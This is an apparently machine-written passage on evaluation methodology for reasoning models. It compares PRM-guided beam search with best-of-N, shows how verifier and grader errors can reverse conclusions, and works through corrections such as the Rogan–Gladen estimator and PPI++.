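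In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, the checkpoint with the highest training reward had a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, depending on the generator's size. The checkpoint with the smallest gap was at most 0.13% below the best.

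## Checking whether a conclusion depends on the scorer

Guided search and best-of-N both rely on a verifier's scores, so if one study finds that guided search is better, a study with a different verifier might find the opposite. The same PRMs ranked in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench, and comparisons between methods, generators and benchmarks can reverse for similar reasons.

### How guided search works

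Best-of-N uses a PRM only on finished answers. In guided search, the PRM also decides which unfinished solutions the generator continues. The most common form is beam search, which works like this with 16 beams and a width of 4:

1. The generator writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best 4.
3. The generator writes 4 continuations of each, which gives 16 longer partial solutions.
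4. Scoring and continuing repeat until the solutions are complete.

Suppose a hard problem takes six steps and the generator gets each one right 40% of the time. A complete solution is then right only 0.4% of the time, and 16 separate solutions include a correct one about 6% of the time. With a PRM that never made mistakes, beam search would find a correct solution more than 99% of the time, because it could build on correct steps in every round. If the PRM discarded all the correct paths in 10% of rounds, that would fall to about 53%. On an easy problem, most of the 16 separate solutions are already right, so beam search can improve little on them, and the PRM could still discard a correct path in any round.

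### A result from one PRM

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared the two methods on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the generator and up to 256 answers per problem. They trained one process reward model on Monte Carlo labels for the generator's own solutions. Both methods, including the one they call "best-of-N", chose the final answer by weighted voting.

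Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. To see why, the problems were sorted into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew. In the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. In the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

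They attribute the losses to search finding solutions that the PRM overrates. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, a more thorough method that writes a few steps ahead before scoring each option, generally did worse than the other methods for the same number of generated answers. This fits their explanation.

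Choosing the better method for each difficulty group came close to best-of-N's accuracy with as little as a quarter of the answers, for example 16 instead of 64. Emadi points out that this count excludes the 2,048 answers per problem used to estimate difficulty, which is 32 times the 64-answer budget. The main version used the answer key to sort the problems by difficulty. A second version sorted them by the PRM's scores, which a deployed system could do, but it lost some of the benefit at higher budgets.

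Snell and colleagues had already seen a sign that the choice of PRM mattered. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, and found that even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes. They suspect it transferred badly because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset.

### The same comparison with seven PRMs

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with seven open PRMs and generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On MATH-500, best-of-N usually won with the Math-Shepherd PRM and the two RLHFlow PRMs, while guided search won with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, search using the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs could do worse than majority voting.

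Liu and colleagues think the weaker PRMs generalise poorly to solutions from generators they weren't trained on. In search, a bad score can lead the generator to continue from a wrong step, whereas in best-of-N it affects only the final choice. Snell and colleagues may have got good results from search on harder problems because their PRM was trained on the generator's own solutions.

But the PRMs also differ in their base models and label quality. Both Skywork and Qwen built theirs on specialised maths models. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar solutions, someone would have to train two PRMs from the same base model with the same labelling method, one on the generator's solutions and one on another model's.

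In one example, the choice of PRM changed the answer that beam search reached. The problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, the search produced a short solution ending in 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6, yet the PRM scored that final line 0.81. With RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, the same generator wrote a solution nearly three times as long and reached the correct answer, 2220. The Mistral PRM was trained on shorter solutions, averaging 237 tokens against 333 for the Deepseek PRM, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this made it favour short steps. Searches with the Deepseek PRM consistently used more tokens, nearly twice as many, so compute differed even when the number of beams was the same.

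The best method also changed with the generator's size and the problem's difficulty. Liu and colleagues called a problem easy if the generator solved it at least 50% of the time, medium if it solved it 10–50% of the time, and hard below that. Diverse tree search is beam search with the beams split into separate groups, so that they don't all continue from the same promising start.

| Generator size (parameters) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
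|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Diverse tree search | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

They used fixed limits because the difficulty of equal-sized groups depends on the generator. Qwen2.5-72B solves 76% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so three of five equal groups would contain only problems that are easy for it. The claim that search helps on the harder problems could therefore be true of one generator and false of another, even with the same problems and the same PRM.

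The rule for combining scores can also change the conclusion. With Skywork-PRM-7B, submitting the solution whose lowest step score was highest gave 83.0% on MATH-500, compared with 86.8% for majority voting. Weighting votes by the last step's score gave 87.0%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, every rule gave between 87.4% and 87.8%. A researcher who tested only the first rule would have concluded that using the Skywork PRM was worse than majority voting.

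### Whether a 1B model beat a 405B model

Liu and colleagues' best-known result is that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters can outperform one with 405 billion. The small model could generate up to 512 answers per problem, with a PRM to guide or select them, while the large one answered once.

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, smaller budget | 66.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 512 answers | 72.2% | 10.0% |
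| Llama-3.1-405B, one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |

The lead on MATH-500 is four problems out of 500, or 0.8 points. Even if the two systems got different results on only 10% of the problems, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points, so they are effectively tied. On AIME, the large model solved seven problems and the small one solved three.

The paper doesn't name the PRM used for the 1B result. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter PRM and 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one, and the paper's summary of its best results lists the 91.0%, so the 1B result may also have used the larger PRM. The "1B" system also included a 32-billion-parameter model to extract the final answers, because the small model didn't always put them in the required format. The 3-point difference between the two PRMs for Qwen2.5-7B is nearly four times the 1B system's 0.8-point lead over the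 405B model.

The control in *Selecting or Solving?* tests whether the verifier should be solving the problems itself, a question that applies even to a smaller PRM. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores 79.8% on MATH-500 with a single answer. A developer with either PRM could therefore do better by running Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct alone than by using the PRM to score the 1B generator's answers.

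The compute comparison has the same problem. Reading or writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If all answers are equally long, writing 512 of them with a 1B model takes about 1.3 times as many operations as writing one with a 405B model. Scoring the 512 answers would add about 9 times the operations of that single 405B answer with a 7B PRM, or 91 times with a 72B PRM.

Liu and colleagues report 3.07 × 10^17 inference operations for their 3B generator and 4.25 × 10^17 for the 405B model. With 256 answers to each of 500 problems, the lower figure works out to about 400 tokens per answer if it covers only the generator, about 120 if it also covers a 7B PRM, and about 16 with a 72B PRM. Solutions to these problems usually need several hundred tokens, so the figure probably leaves out the PRM.

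The result therefore measures the 1B generator and the PRM together. The generator scored 26.0% with one answer, 39.0% with majority voting and 66.2% with the PRM. This is good evidence that a strong PRM can improve a weak generator's score far more than voting can. It doesn't show that the generator is as capable as the 405B model, which would probably also improve with a PRM. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rose from 87.2% with majority voting to 91.8% with a PRM.

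### One scorer, two benchmarks

A conclusion can also reverse when only the benchmark changes. In Iyengar's tests, Weaver's combined score selected better answers than LLM judges on MATH-500, but on GPQA it did worse than a single judge call, at about 43% against 46–49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported a gain for Weaver on GPQA. The generator may partly explain the conflict, since their main results used answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Iyengar's used Llama-3.1-70B.

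Measuring a verifier across all problems together can also make it look better at selection than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a patch verifier had an AUROC of 0.79 when patches for different problems were pooled, but 0.75 when it ranked patches for the same problem. Scores were higher on problems that the agent solved more often, so part of the pooled figure came from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among patches for one problem. A test of selection should therefore calculate AUROC within each problem and average the results.

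### The grader is a scorer too

Every accuracy figure above came from a grader, whose mistakes can reverse a conclusion just as a verifier's can.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often answer-only graders accept flawed reasoning. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, they had people check solutions with correct final answers for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. In one of these solutions, the model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification. Like Stroebl and colleagues, they use "false positive rate" to mean one minus precision, which here is the share of accepted solutions that are flawed.

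For Qwen2.5-Math-72B with best-of-256, the flawed share rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, as it did in the expert labels for ProcessBench. It also varied between models. On AIME problems, it was higher for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B than for the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Grading the reasoning as well as the answer would therefore lower some models' scores more than others'. The size of the effect depends on what counts as a flaw. Wang and colleagues counted a missing derivation as one, which is reasonable for a proof but strict for a user who only needs the number.

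These lucky answers also inflate coverage, which makes a perfect verifier look more valuable than it is. When people graded the AIME solutions, the gap between coverage and best-of-N became much smaller, because part of the original gap came from solutions that a careful verifier should reject.

Graders also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based graders accept 86–93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35–58% on general-science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four common maths graders on answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. The rewrites were deliberately varied, so the graders would probably reject fewer answers in ordinary use. Still, two generators that format their answers differently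 could get very different scores for equally correct answers.

One of the graders accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grew with the number. For example, it would accept 12,346 when the answer was 12,345. This couldn't affect scores on AIME, where answers never exceed 999, but it could affect scores on other benchmarks.

These differences can affect published comparisons. Gupta and Joshi note that one training method, which rewards a generator for the probability it assigns to the reference answer, gets different scores in different papers because the papers use different graders. Copying a baseline's score from another paper is therefore risky unless both papers used the same grader with the same settings.

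### A worked reversal

Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%. The grader accepts 95% of correct answers from both, but it accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's. The table shows what happens to 100 answers from each.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 55 |
| Correct answers accepted | 57 | 52.25 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 18 |
| Measured accuracy | 61% | 70.25% |

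B appears to be 9 points ahead when it is really 5 points behind. The gap between the two false positive rates is smaller than some that Zhou and colleagues measured.

If the developer knows the error rates, the true accuracy *p* follows from the measured accuracy *m*:

*p* = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.60 for A and (0.7025 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.55 for B. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds confidence intervals. The paper also shows that raw scores are too high when true accuracy is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when it is above. For a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, this threshold is 75%.

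### When the correction fails

The correction needs separate error rates for each system. If a developer uses one set of rates for both, the FPR cancels out of the comparison and the corrected difference is

(*m*_A − *m*_B) / (TPR − FPR).

If the verifier is better than chance, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw difference. Correcting both scores with the same rates therefore never reverses a wrong ranking, and it makes the false lead larger. If the developer measured both rates on A's answers and applied them to B, B's corrected score would be 71%, even further from the truth than its raw score.

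*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. On biology, the judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A comparison that assumed the same rates for both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. On maths, where the judge was better, the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but their raw scores differed by 4.6 points in the other direction.

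Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies any error when that difference is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires the difference to be nonzero, but results become unstable well before it reaches zero. Small samples cause similar errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of a judge's error rate was based on only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero.

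In the worked example, suppose the developer labels 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each system and has plenty of unlabelled ones. The margin of error on the corrected difference is about 10 points, twice the true gap. To reduce it to 5 points, the developer would need to label about 390 answers of each kind from each system. The developer could get the same precision by labelling 780 randomly chosen answers from each system and ignoring the automatic grader. A grader this lenient towards B therefore doesn't reduce the labelling needed, though a better one would.

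An alternative called PPI++ starts with the accuracy on the hand-labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust it:

labelled accuracy + λ × (share of all answers accepted − share of labelled answers accepted),

where the developer chooses λ to reduce the uncertainty. It doesn't divide by TPR − FPR, and in Fiedler's simulations it coped much better with weak judges. But it needs labelled answers from every system, and Lee and colleagues warn that methods of this type can be biased if the labelled answers are easier or harder than the rest.

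When a verifier has selected the submitted answers, any correction for grader error has to use error rates measured on a labelled sample of those answers. Rates measured on ordinary samples are unsafe because selection favours wrong answers that look right, and a grader similar to the verifier will tend to accept them too. In the extreme case, where the same model selects and grades, every submitted answer passes.

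### A procedure for checking a conclusion

The following procedure tests whether a claim such as "guided search beats best-of-N" depends on the scorer:

1. Record every component that affects a score, including the verifier, its prompt and threshold, the rule for combining step scores, the program that extracts final answers, and the grader.
2. Repeat the comparison with a second verifier from another model family. Best-of-N can reuse the same answers, but guided search has to run again because the verifier influences what the generator writes.
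3. Measure TPR and FPR separately for each generator and difficulty band, using labelled answers from the method under test. Define the bands by fixed solve rates.
4. Retune the threshold and the scoring rule for each generator and verifier on half of the problems, then compare the methods on the other half.
5. Include a single answer, majority voting, a perfect verifier and the verifier's own answers as baselines. Give majority voting the same total compute, counting the cost of the checks and of estimating difficulty.
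6. Grade the results with a second grader, and have people read a sample of both accepted and rejected answers.

With Xin's approach, researchers can easily test a grader before using it, without human labelling. They give it the answer key's own answers, then equivalent rewrites, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and then near misses. Any rejected rewrite or accepted near miss is an error.

The baselines show how much of the possible improvement a verifier achieves:

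(accuracy with the verifier − majority voting) / (coverage − majority voting).

In Weaver's published averages, this ratio is (87.7 − 72.2) / (91.9 − 72.2), or 79%. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the Video-Holmes questions, it is about 16%. On multiple-choice questions, guessing alone can produce high coverage. With four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so even a perfect verifier's score means little.

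If the ranking stays the same with both verifiers and both graders, the developer has reason to credit the method. If it changes with the verifier, the developer should name the verifier in the claim, as in "beam search beats best-of-N for Llama-3.1-8B with a Skywork PRM". If a lead disappears after retuning, the original threshold probably suited one generator better than the other. For open-ended tasks, the comparison should also include judges who don't see the rubric, because in the medical rubric study a better verifier didn't fix a rubric with important omissions.

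Small reversals may be due to chance. With 500 problems in three equal difficulty bands, each band has about 167. If two methods get different results on 10% of the problems in a band, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 5 points. A 3-point lead that reverses when the PRM changes is therefore weak evidence that the PRM matters, and the developer needs more problems before deciding.
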